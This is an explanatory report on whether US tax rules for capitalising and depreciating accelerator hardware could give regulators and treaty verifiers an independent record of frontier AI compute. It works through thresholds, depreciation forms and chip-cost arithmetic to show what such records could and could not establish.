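# Could tax rules for capitalising and depreciating computing hardware create a verifiable record of frontier AI compute use?

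## What would tax records have to prove about AI compute?

In most countries, a company that buys a machine that will last for years capitalises it for tax purposes, meaning that it records the purchase as a lasting asset rather than an ordinary running cost. It then deducts the cost under special rules, usually over several years. This deduction is called depreciation, and to support it the company has to keep records of what it bought, when and for how much. Companies that build advanced AI systems buy computing hardware by the tens of thousands of units, so tax offices already oversee records of much of it. It is much less clear whether an outsider could use those records to check what a developer says about its computing.

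The relevant hardware is mostly accelerators, which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100 graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's TPU. Developers use them mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its numerical parameters over vast amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Many accelerators can do either, and the purchase does not determine which one a chip will be used for.

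### Why regulators count compute

Compute, the amount of calculation done or available, attracts regulators because it is easier to track and control than the other ingredients of AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that people can share data, algorithms and trained models very easily. Chips are physical objects from a highly concentrated supply chain, their owners can deny others access to them, and large numbers of them need a lot of electricity. Their work can also be counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one basic arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point.

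Two laws now set thresholds in that unit. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so is classed as a model with systemic risk. This rule is in the text in force since the summer, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives as consolidated on 27 July 2026. The European Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act.

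California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive. The total includes operations the developer uses for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. California's Department of Technology must review the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after. Among other things, it must consider whether outsiders can tell who is covered, with the aim of definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

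Developers currently supply the compute figure themselves. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to describe California's approach, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies get powers to check it. New York and Illinois have taken up similar frameworks. An independent record of who has how much hardware would help all of these regulators, and tax files might provide one.

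### The arithmetic of a training run

The compute in a training run is a product of four numbers:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

The peak is the fastest rate one chip can reach. Utilisation is the share of that peak which the run achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Take 10,000 accelerators with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, a round number of the right order for a recent data-centre GPU, and run them at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

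10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 10,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about three times the European threshold, which the same cluster would cross after 29 days, and under a third of the Californian threshold, which it would cross after 289 days.

A purchase record directly shows one of the four numbers, the count of chips. If it names the chip model, the verifier (the regulator, auditor or treaty body that wants to check the claim) can look up the peak. Utilisation and active seconds depend on how the company runs the cluster, and it has no ordinary accounting reason to record them alongside the price. If two companies bought the same 10,000 accelerators on the same day, and one used them to train a model for 90 days while the other used them to answer chatbot queries all year, their accounting entries for the hardware could be identical.

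Tax records are also organised by taxpayer and year, whereas both legal thresholds apply to individual models. California's count can keep growing as the developer modifies a model. Even perfect tax records would have to be combined with other evidence to connect a company's chips to a particular model.

### One server in two sets of books

Suppose a US company pays $300,000 for a server with eight accelerators. The company adds the server to its fixed-asset register, the internal list of its capital assets, with the cost, the date, and often a location and serial number. The recorded cost is the server's basis for tax purposes. Depreciation begins when the server is placed in service, which means it is ready and available for its assigned use, so a server still in its crate cannot be depreciated yet.

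The company estimates the server's useful life in its published accounts. If it chooses six years and spreads the cost evenly, it reports an expense of $50,000 a year, so that investors can see what the business cost to run in each year the server earned money.

For tax depreciation, by contrast, Congress assigns each class of equipment a recovery period (five years for computers), partly to avoid disputes between companies and the tax office over estimates. Congress also uses the timing of deductions to encourage investment, and bonus depreciation currently lets a company deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment in the first year. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, deducting $300,000 at once cuts that year's tax by $63,000. Under the six-year schedule, the company would save the same total more slowly, at $10,500 a year.

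After a full year, the server is worth $250,000 in the published accounts and zero for tax, but it still computes as fast as it did the day it arrived. Depreciated value is therefore a nearly useless measure of compute. A verifier would want the unadjusted basis, which is the $300,000 before any depreciation, along with the date and a decent description of the item. The two sets of books can also cover different groups of companies, because a parent's published accounts usually include foreign subsidiaries that its US tax return leaves out. A gap between the totals is normal and is not by itself evidence of wrongdoing.

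### Five claims inside one phrase

"A verifiable record of compute use" sounds like one thing. It contains at least five claims, and the evidence for one may be no help with the next:

1. The chips exist, in a stated number and of a stated type.
2. A named party owns them.
3. They are at a stated place.
4. A named party uses them, who may be a tenant or cloud customer of the owner.
5. They carried out a stated computation, such as one training run of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or no run above 10^25.

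Arms-control thinking about AI has mostly focused on the earlier claims. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches a duty to keep an international body informed of the existence, locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers of advanced AI chips. This duty would cover the first and third claims but not the last.

Public data already supports the second claim, about ownership, for many more chips than the third, about location. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the company that owns them, but the facilities it had identified held only 15%. Part of that gap exists because the search covered only large and visible facilities. But company documents and sales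 figures also often show who owns chips without showing where they are. The paper puts the reliable limit of satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is roughly the size of the cluster in the worked example. For smaller clusters, paper records start to look more attractive.

The fifth claim is hardest to prove in its negative form, which a limit on training would need. To show that it has run nothing above a threshold, a developer has to account for everything its chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) describes a method for this called compute accounting, in which the developer proves what each workload was and shows that the workloads add up to the full capacity of its data centres. This proof is only as reliable as the capacity figure. Tax records could help check that figure even if they contain nothing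 about use. If a developer declares 10,000 accelerators but its asset records indicate 14,000, the undeclared 4,000 could do about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The smallest discrepancy that matters depends on the rule being enforced. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the caps on training compute range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and under the strictest proposal, monitoring would start at 16 H100s, or two of the servers described above. A shortfall of 4,000 chips ought to stand out in a company's books, but one of 16 probably would not.

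### What makes a record verifiable

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) use "verify" to mean the ability to detect non-compliance, ideally through early and reliable warning signs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) add that a verifier should not assume declarations are truthful, and that a good mechanism would "make it difficult to lie without getting caught". By that standard, a company's own register is only a declaration, even if it is neatly kept.

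A verifier needs some evidence that the company did not write itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a log of what AI agents do cannot prove its own completeness, because an unlogged action leaves no gap. An asset register has the same problem, since a server left off it leaves no blank row. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes using sales records from chipmakers and distributors, which domestic authorities could compare with the clusters that owners have declared. Comparing a tax entry with the supplier's invoice would be a more limited check of the same kind.

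False statements also have to carry a penalty, and the penalty has to apply to the claim being verified. Tax law punishes statements that misstate tax, so a company that records a training cluster as "computer equipment" has told the tax office nothing false and faces no tax penalty for leaving out the cluster's purpose. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. These fines can penalise a false statement about a model, but they do not by themselves produce an outside count of the chips.

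The verifier also needs timely access to the record. US law keeps tax returns confidential, so an AI regulator cannot get them just by asking. The return may also arrive too late. Suppose a company bought accelerators in January 2026 and immediately began a 90-day run. With the usual extension, it could file its return for that year as late as October 2027, about eighteen months after the run ended. Wasil and colleagues consider detection early if it happens before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. An annual return will rarely make that possible, though it may still be useful for checking a declaration afterwards.

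### Financial records in existing proposals

Writers on AI verification have paid little attention to financial evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, six would track chip production, and five would require reports of compute use. Two proposals, one by Wasil and colleagues and one by Scher and Thiergart, include financial intelligence, which is the monitoring of money flows for signs of a hidden project. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not legal or commercial obstacles, so it doesn't discuss tax law.

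Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could require banks to flag large or unusual purchases of specialised AI hardware, watch payments to known chipmakers and compare the results with customs data. Their precedent is the US system of suspicious activity reports, in which banks alert the Treasury's financial crimes unit. In the early 2010s, one such report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and resulted in the seizure of more than $100 million. Wasil and colleagues concede that a determined buyer can obscure who is paying.

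Scher and Thiergart cover the subject in two sentences of a long table of mechanisms. They reason that a covert AI project might leave a substantial money trail because AI projects are expensive, and that intelligence agencies could look for purchases of chips, raw materials and data-centre components. They rate the feasibility as high, with less than a year to implement, but this assumes political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their feasibility estimates. A later paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), suggests that a governing body could audit organisations it suspects of undisclosed compute purchases, which is a little closer to tax practice.

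All of this is intelligence work, in which an agency follows payments because it suspects somebody. Depreciation records are in some ways better, because companies produce them routinely, whether or not anyone suspects them, and because they describe assets still in hand as well as the payments that bought them. However, Wasil and colleagues class financial intelligence among the methods that a state can use without the other side's consent, and a foreign verifier could hardly read another country's tax files without that consent. None of these works sets out how depreciation records would serve as evidence of compute. The case for and against them has to be assembled from tax law and from a verification literature written about other records.

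## What must a company record when it buys accelerators and writes them off?

Suppose a US company signs a contract in March 2025 for 1,250 of the eight-accelerator servers described earlier. At $300,000 per server, the 10,000 accelerators cost $375 million. The company starts the servers up in September 2025 and files its return for that year in October 2026. The return reports the deduction to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax office. The company keeps a much larger set of supporting records, which contains most of what a verifier would want.

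### From the order to the deduction

Section 263(a) of the Internal Revenue Code and the IRS regulations under it require the company to capitalise the $375 million. The servers' basis also includes sales tax and usually delivery and installation costs, which the example omits.

The company can start depreciating the servers once it has placed them in service. Servers with power and a working network count as in service even if no job is running on them, but servers in a warehouse waiting for a grid connection do not. To defend the date, the company would keep delivery notes, installation records and test results. But the date doesn't have to be very precise. If the company deducts the full cost in the first year, the deduction is the same for any date within that tax year. Records that satisfy the IRS could therefore leave a verifier unsure whether a cluster started work in February or November,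 which matters a lot if a training run takes 90 days.

The servers also need a tax class. Companies look this up in Revenue Procedure 87-56, which lists computers under asset class 00.12, "Information Systems". An earlier version of the list, the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 83-35* (1983), describes this class as computers and peripherals "used in administering normal business transactions and the maintenance of business records", and the current list keeps that wording. Training a language model doesn't fit that description well, but the deduction is the same either way. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 4562*, the form on which companies claim depreciation, five-year property also includes equipment for research and experimentation and "qualified technological equipment", which by law covers computers. The company can depreciate the servers over five years under any of these categories.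 None of them separates an accelerator from an ordinary server or an office laptop, and the company has no tax reason to separate them either.

The normal five-year schedule would spread the deductions over six tax years because it starts and ends mid-year. Bonus depreciation replaces this with a single deduction. In July 2025 Congress restored the 100% rate for property that a company both acquires and places in service after 19 January 2025. Notice 2026-11, which the IRS (2026) issued in January, gives interim rules for applying the rate. In the example, the company deducts all $375 million for 2025 and saves $78.75 million in tax.

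The cut-off date gives the company a strong reason to keep its contract. Under the notice, a company that buys under a binding written contract acquires the property on the date of the contract, or later if a cancellation period has yet to end or conditions have yet to be met. If this company had signed on 17 January 2025 instead of in March, it could have deducted only $195 million in the first year: 40% at once, or $150 million, plus 20% of the remaining $225 million as ordinary depreciation. Its 2025 tax bill would have been $37.8 million higher, although it would have recovered the difference over the following years. *IRS Issues Interim Guidance on Bonus Depreciation Rules*, from the accounting firm BDO, warns that companies may have to review their contracts to establish the date. The same contracts would interest a verifier because they should give the quantity and model of the hardware,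 often months before delivery.

The last step is disposal, which the final regulations that the IRS published in the Federal Register (2014) define as a transfer of ownership or a permanent withdrawal from use. Selling, scrapping and abandoning the servers all count. Suppose the company sells all 1,250 servers in 2029 for $75 million. It has already deducted their whole cost, so the full $75 million is taxable income. This is called recapture, because the government takes back part of an earlier deduction when the company sells the asset for more than its remaining tax value.

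The main rules and records for each step are:

| Step | Main federal rules | Typical records |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Code §§ 263(a), 1012; Reg. § 1.263(a)-2 | Contract, purchase order, invoice, proof of payment |
| Placing in service | Code § 167; Reg. § 1.167(a)-11(e)(1) | Delivery, installation and test records |
| Assigning a class | Code § 168(e); Rev. Proc. 87-56, class 00.12 | Tax class in the fixed-asset register |
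| Taking the deduction | Code § 168(k); Reg. § 1.168(k)-2; Notice 2026-11 | Form 4562 and its workpapers |
| Selling or scrapping | Code § 1245; Reg. § 1.168(i)-8 | Bill of sale or scrapping record; Form 4797 for a sale |
| Keeping the records | Code § 6001; Reg. § 1.6001-1 | All of the above |

### What the IRS receives

Very little of this is on the tax return. The company enters its bonus depreciation on line 14 of Form 4562, as one total for almost all the qualifying property it placed in service that year. Most equipment with a recovery period of 20 years or less qualifies, as does some software, so the total would combine the servers with generators, cooling units, network switches and office furniture. If these other items cost $125 million, line 14 would show $500 million, without listing the amount spent on accelerators separately.

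Five-year equipment has its own line, 19b, but under the IRS instructions companies must subtract any bonus deduction before they enter the basis there. Accelerators that get a 100% deduction therefore add nothing to the one line that would have separated them from longer-lived equipment. Even without the bonus, line 19b would mix computers with photocopiers, chip-making machinery and research equipment. It has no space for the number of items or their address. Companies give the month of first service for buildings but not for servers.

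The form gives a weak indication of where equipment is used. A company must depreciate equipment used mainly outside the United States under the slower Alternative Depreciation System, and can't take the bonus on it. The company reports this equipment on a separate line, along with some other property, including anything for which it has chosen the slower system. The form doesn't name the country.

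The return can contain more detail about small purchases than about large ones. A company that uses section 179 of the code, a write-off mainly for smaller businesses, must give a short description and the cost of each property. The limit for 2025 is $2.5 million, and it falls by a dollar for every dollar of qualifying equipment above $4 million, so it reaches zero at $6.5 million, the price of about 21 of these servers. A company with a few cars also lists their makes and models on Form 4562, but it doesn't do this for accelerators, even if it has 10,000.

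The servers add nothing to Form 4562 in later years, because the company has no cost left to deduct. The IRS generally doesn't ask for details of older assets with the return, but it tells companies that the information behind the deduction "must be part of your permanent records".

### What stays with the company

The company's tax workpapers show how it calculated the figure on line 14. They would normally list the year's additions with their cost, class, acquisition date, date in service and bonus percentage. They would also reconcile the tax figures with the published accounts. Section 7602 of the code lets an IRS examiner demand any books or records that may be relevant to a return, including the workpapers and the fixed-asset register they draw on.

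Federal tax law requires less detail in that register than a verifier might want. IRS guidance for examiners cites regulation 1.167(a)-7(c), which requires a company's books to show the basis and depreciation of each account. An account can hold one asset or many. The general rule, as published by FindLaw, allows a business to put everything it owns in one account, or to keep separate accounts by location, purchase date, cost or use. The rules for modern equipment are stricter and let a company pool only assets from the same tax year with the same depreciation terms. All 1,250 servers would meet those conditions, so the company could still put them in one account.

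A company could therefore comply with a single row in its asset register for "GPU servers, $375,000,000". No federal depreciation rule requires a serial number or the name of a building. A well-run company would probably record both anyway, because it has to find, repair and insure the machines. A verifier who used the register would be relying on each company's own record-keeping habits, which may differ.

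The contracts, invoices, packing lists and payment records are the most useful documents. An invoice normally gives the supplier, model, quantity, unit price and delivery address, and a packing list may add serial numbers. The supplier, the carrier and the bank also have their own records of the sale, so the purchase documents are much better evidence than the register, which the company writes alone. But they are not filed with the tax return. Examiners see them only after asking for them, and usually only for the items they choose to check.

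### How individual servers disappear into larger entries

Under the Federal Register regulations, each item in the computer class is a separate asset when the company disposes of it. If the company fits new accelerators into an old server, the addition is also a separate asset. The company should normally identify which asset it disposed of and the year that asset entered service.

However, the regulations allow estimates for pooled assets when the company's records make exact identification impracticable. The company may assume that it disposed of the oldest items first, or use a table that estimates how many items of each age are still in use. It may also estimate the original cost of a disposed item by any reasonable method, such as adjusting the price of its replacement for inflation. These estimates are good enough for calculating tax but much worse for counting compute, because they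 may remove the wrong accelerator from the books, and a new one can be several times as fast as one bought a few years earlier.

General asset accounts also make it harder to count accelerators from tax records. A company can choose to group assets from the same year in one account and depreciate them as a single asset, if they have the same depreciation terms and bonus percentage. It does this by ticking a box on line 18 of Form 4562. If it later sells some of the assets, it reports the proceeds as income, but the account's unadjusted basis normally stays the same. If the company puts all 1,250 servers in such an account and sells 500 of them in 2028, it will have 6,000 accelerators left, but the account's unadjusted basis will still be $375 million. Unadjusted basis is the best tax figure for estimating compute, but here it would overstate the company's hardware by two-thirds.

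Nvidia also sells whole racks that combine 72 accelerators with ordinary processors and network switches. A company can reasonably record such a rack as one asset at one price. A verifier can look up the number of accelerators if the description names the product, but needs the invoice if the description is only "AI rack" or "data hall 3, phase 2".

Computing power is even harder to infer from the recorded cost of self-built systems. Google, for example, designs its own TPUs and has other companies manufacture them, so it would have separate bills for chip fabrication, memory, packaging and assembly rather than an invoice for a finished accelerator at a market price. Tax law also requires companies that build their own equipment to add some indirect costs to its basis, and they report the total of these additions on lines 23a and 23b of Form 4562. Two companies with equally fast clusters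 could therefore record very different costs if one bought its accelerators and the other designed them.

The bonus rules create some extra records for self-built equipment. Under the IRS notice, the acquisition date depends on when significant physical work began. A company may instead use the date on which it had incurred more than 10% of the total cost, which requires a dated record of spending during construction. If work on a large system began before 20 January 2025, the company can choose to claim the 100% rate for components that it acquired or started building later. But *Restored 100% bonus depreciation* (2026), by the accounting firm RSM, points out that the regulations don't define a component, so one company might list individual servers while another treats a whole row of racks as a single component.

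### What a cost segregation study documents

Data centre owners often commission another record, a cost segregation study, in which engineers and accountants divide the cost of a facility among the tax classes. A commercial building takes 39 years to write off, but some of its parts qualify for five, seven or 15 years, so identifying them saves the owner money. BDO's *Data Center Dangers Strategic Depreciation and Tax Planning* advises owners to break out these costs in their construction contracts, because the general contractor has the clearest view of each line item. The study cannot be finalised until the project is complete.

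A study like this covers one site and might list its switchgear, backup power, cooling units and cabling, with a cost for each. Engineers commonly divide the electrical system by how much of its load serves equipment and how much serves the building, so the study may document how much power the site has for computing. A verifier could use that figure to check whether a building could support 10,000 accelerators, which would need about 10 megawatts.

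An engineer's study of the building is much weaker evidence that the accelerators are there. Servers are plainly five-year property, so they don't need an engineer to classify them and the study may leave them out. The owner may also buy them after the study is finished, or a tenant may bring its own. Full bonus depreciation has also made part of the study less important for federal tax. Owners can now deduct the full cost of five-, seven- and 15-year property in the first year, so the most valuable distinction is between these classes and the 39-year building. Owners still have some reason to separate the shorter classes, since they can decline the bonus for one class and take it for another.

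### How long the records last

Companies must keep tax records for as long as the contents "may become material" to the administration of a tax law, a standard repeated in the IRS notice. The law doesn't set a fixed number of years for depreciation records. In practice, the limit depends on how long the IRS can reopen a return, normally three years after filing. That period is longer if the company left out a large part of its income, and unlimited for fraud.

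For the deduction in the example, the normal period would end in October 2029. But the company also needs the purchase records to calculate its gain when it sells the servers. If it sells them in 2029 and files that year's return in October 2030, it could need the records until October 2033, about eight years after the servers went into use. If it keeps the servers longer, it would need the records for longer too. A company whose deduction produces a loss may have to support that loss when it uses it in a later year, and an AI developer that is not yet profitable might not use it for a long time.

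### Does an immediate write-off destroy the trail?

Writing off servers in full in the first year removes a useful part of the tax record. Under a five-year schedule, the company would have to include the servers in its depreciation calculations for six tax years, and an examiner would have another chance to ask about them in each year's workpapers. After a full write-off in 2025, the company has no federal depreciation to calculate for them in 2026 or later.

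The company still documents the purchase well because it has to defend the deduction. Claiming $375 million in one year also gives auditors more reason to examine the first return than they would have for any single year's return under a slower schedule. If the company later sells the servers, it has to report the income. The original invoices matter less by then because the company has no remaining cost to subtract, but the sale produces new documents that the buyer can confirm.

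A verifier should trust tax records more on how many accelerators a company received than on how many it still has. If a company scraps a server halfway through a normal depreciation schedule, it can deduct the remaining cost, so it has a reason to record the event promptly. A server with zero basis gives no such deduction. The company's federal return would look the same whether it scrapped the 1,250 servers in 2029 or kept them running, and leaving scrapped servers on its register would not increase its tax.

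A company taxable in some states has to keep a second, slower depreciation calculation for hardware it has already written off federally. California does not follow the federal bonus rules, as BDO notes, and several other states have rejected the 2025 change in whole or in part. New York has disallowed bonus depreciation for most property since 2003, and corporations there recalculate their depreciation on Form CT-399.

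That calculation can include hardware outside the state. States normally start with the income of a whole business and tax a share of it, so a company that does business in California may have to recalculate the depreciation on servers in Texas. If it scraps the servers early, it may still have some basis left to deduct for state tax purposes, which gives it a reason to record the disposal. Bills in Congress to withdraw bonus depreciation from some data centres would also bring back a multi-year schedule at the federal level.

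Some companies will choose to keep a federal depreciation schedule. Bonus depreciation applies automatically unless a company opts out, which it can do for a whole class of property in a given year. RSM suggests that the full deduction may not suit businesses that already have losses to use up, and several AI developers have such losses. If the company in the example opted out for five-year property, the whole $375 million would be included in the basis on line 19b, and the servers would stay in its federal depreciation calculations until 2030.

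## How much computing power can be read off the books?

Suppose a company's books for 2025 show $1 billion of new AI equipment, with no further detail. To work out how large a training run this could support, a verifier has to estimate how much of the money was spent on accelerators, divide by the price of a chip, multiply by the chip's peak speed and then apply the compute formula to a run of, say, 90 days. Public data exist for all of this except utilisation, which companies rarely disclose. The figures below assume utilisation of 30% to 50%.

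### A billion dollars of equipment

Nvidia's B300 is the natural chip to start with. Most buyers get it as part of a larger system called the GB300. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2025, GB300s made up just over half of the $60 billion that companies spent on the AI chips it tracks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data gives a price range of $38,000 to $49,000 per GB300 chip, and its sales table uses $43,000. Nvidia has since begun shipping a successor, Rubin, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the quarter that ended in July 2026, so Rubin purchases should first appear in tax returns for 2026.

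The share of the money that goes on chips depends on what else the company has put under the same heading. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates that a GB300 rack with 72 chips costs about $4 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. At $43,000 each, the chips make up 77% of that. A cluster also needs a network between the racks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres assumes $26 billion of servers and network equipment per gigawatt of computing power. By its allowances for surrounding electronics, a gigawatt would run about 410,000 of these chips. That comes to about $63,000 per chip, of which the chip itself is 68%. The same model adds $12 billion per gigawatt for land, buildings and utilities. If the $1 billion includes those too, only 46% of it went on chips. For the total on line 14 of the depreciation form, the share would probably be between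 46% and 68%, because that total includes generators and cooling units but not land or most of the building.

Epoch AI rates the peak speed of a B300 at 5.0 × 10^15 operations per second, about 2.5 times that of an H100. The B300's figure is five times the round number in the first section's example, partly because the chip is newer and partly because Epoch AI counts 8-bit arithmetic, which it believes most frontier training runs now use. The peak would be about half as high with 16-bit arithmetic.

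| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the $1 billion covers | Whole site | Servers and network | Server racks only |
| Share spent on accelerators | 46% | 68% | 77% |
| Price per chip | $49,000 | $43,000 | $38,000 |
| Number of chips | 9,400 | 15,800 | 20,300 |
| Peak FLOP per second | 4.7 × 10^19 | 7.9 × 10^19 | 1.0 × 10^20 |
| Assumed utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 90-day run, FLOP | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^26 |

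Even the low case is above both legal thresholds, though only slightly above California's 10^26. The middle case is about half the size of the largest training run known as of mid-2026, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The same arithmetic is more useful for ruling companies out. In the high case, a company would need about $25 million of GB300 equipment to reach the European threshold in 90 days and about $250 million to reach California's. A company with much less than that on its books could not have done such a run in that time unless it rented chips or had a large older fleet. Larger holdings show only that a company could have done the run.

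### What drives the spread

The high case in the table is 3.6 times the low case. The accelerator share and utilisation each contribute a factor of about 1.7, and the chip price about 1.3. But all three columns assume that the verifier knows the company bought GB300s, which can't be determined from a figure of $1 billion alone.

Google and Amazon pay much less for the accelerators they design themselves than they would pay Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v7, which is 2.3 times as fast as an H100, costs about $11,700 per chip. That is 3.4 times as much computing per dollar of chip as a GB300 provides. The advantage shrinks when the rest of the cluster is included, because cheap chips still need racks, cables and switches. If each watt of TPU needs as much surrounding equipment as a watt of GB300, chips would make up about 46% of Google's spending on servers and network, and $1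 billion would buy 39,000 TPUs. At 40% utilisation, those could do 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A company that spent the same sum on H100s, which Nvidia was still selling in small numbers at the end of 2025, could do only about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

The chip model is the largest source of uncertainty, contributing a factor of more than three. A verifier who knows neither the model nor what the money covers faces a range of about tenfold, from 7 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP. Learning that the chips are GB300s cuts the range to 3.6-fold. An invoice listing the model and quantity cuts it to 1.7-fold, a far greater reduction than any refinement of the price estimates would give. The remaining uncertainty is all due to utilisation.

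However, two mistakes would each throw the estimate off by a factor of two. One is miscounting the GPUs on an invoice. The name GB200, for example, can refer to a "superchip" with two GPUs, so a rack listed as having 36 superchips may be the same as one listed as having 72 GPUs. The other is taking speeds straight from Nvidia's data sheets, which normally give figures that rely on sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. Epoch AI halves those figures because, to its knowledge, most frontier training doesn't use the shortcut.

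Rack prices are also less certain than they appear in the table. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, a page on an investment firm's site, lists reports of $6 million to $6.5 million for a GB300 rack. That is well above both Morgan Stanley's figure and the $3.7 million to $4 million that Apple reportedly paid. At $6.25 million a rack, $1 billion would buy 11,500 chips rather than 18,000.

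The share of the price that goes to GPUs is also changing. Morgan Stanley expects large cloud companies to pay $7.8 million for a Rubin rack. Its 72 GPUs, at $55,000 each, would make up only 51% of that, largely because memory has become so expensive. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that Bernstein, another investment firm, puts the price at $9.1 million. A verifier who applied 2025 ratios to a 2026 purchase of Rubin racks would count almost twice as many chips as the company had received, and would then have to correct for each chip being faster.

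Epoch AI has in effect tested this kind of conversion from the seller's side. It divided Nvidia's reported revenue from AI computing by estimated chip prices and compared the results with totals that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave for sales outside China up to October 2025. For the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, it got 2.54 million chips against Huang's 3 million, about 15% too few. For the older Hopper generation, it got 4.3 million against 4 million. That is a good result, but Epoch AI had two advantages that one company's books would not offer. It knew roughly how the revenue split between generations, and some of the errors in individual prices would cancel out over millions of chips.

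### From purchases to an installed fleet

A company can use chips it bought in earlier years as well as this year's purchases. To estimate the whole fleet, the verifier starts with last year's total, adds the new chips and subtracts those no longer in the fleet. The verifier has to do this year by year and in units of compute, because a dollar buys more computing every year. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of the chips sold grew by about 49% a year on average from 2023 to 2025, but by 91% between 2024 and 2025.

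Take a company that spent $1 billion on servers and network equipment in 2023, $2 billion in 2024 and $4 billion in 2025. Assume 68% of each year's spending went on chips and the company paid Epoch AI's average prices, which for the H100 were $30,000 in 2023 and $28,000 in 2024. The last column converts the chips to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed.

| Year | Spending | Chips bought | H100-equivalents |
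|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1 billion | 22,700 H100s | 22,700 |
| 2024 | $2 billion | 48,600 H100s | 48,600 |
| 2025 | $4 billion | 63,300 GB300s | 160,000 |
| Total | $7 billion | 134,600 | 231,300 |

If the company scraps everything from 2023, it loses 17% of its chips but only 10% of its computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* makes no explicit deduction for retirements because sales have grown so fast that old chips are a small part of the total.

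The verifier's assumption about how long chips last can therefore matter little, as long as purchases keep growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. For a company whose purchases grow at that rate, assuming that chips last six years rather than three raises the estimated fleet by only 6%. If its purchases are flat, the same change doubles the estimate. If an international agreement stopped new purchases altogether, only retirements would change the fleet, so a verifier would depend most on disposal records just when companies had the most reason to keep old chips running.

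A small share of a fleet can also provide a lot of compute. The 22,700 H100s from 2023 alone could do about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, which is over California's threshold. A verifier who ignored them because they were old could miss a whole frontier training run.

The useful lives in companies' published accounts do not reliably show when to subtract a server from a company's fleet. A server bought in 2020 with a five-year life may still be running after 2025, or it may have failed or been sold years earlier. The National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) cites press reports that H100 systems trade at less than half the price of new ones by their third year. A company that buys them second-hand gets at least twice as many chips for its money as a verifier using new prices would estimate. If the seller's records of the sale are poor, the same chips may also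 be counted in both fleets.

The gross cost of equipment in published accounts is a better starting point. It normally includes assets until the company disposes of them. Meta had $98.0 billion of "servers and network assets" at the end of 2025, up from $68.4 billion a year earlier, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*, taken from its annual report. If the whole $29.6 billion increase had gone on GB300 clusters, it would have bought about 470,000 chips. However, Meta also buys ordinary servers. Its total purchases were also probably larger than $29.6 billion, because the increase is net of disposals.

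The accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent, are even harder to read. They combine servers with data centre land and buildings under "technical infrastructure", of which servers and network equipment made up approximately 60%, according to a note (edgar.tools, 2026). Alphabet also had $78.6 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of 2025. Some of that is presumably half-finished buildings and some may be accelerators waiting for power, but the balance sheet doesn't separate them.

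### The dispute over useful lives

For several years the largest buyers lengthened their estimates of how long their servers would last. Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022, and Meta went from four to five in two steps, according to The Stack's *Meta extends server life again*. Amazon raised its estimate from five years to six in January 2024.

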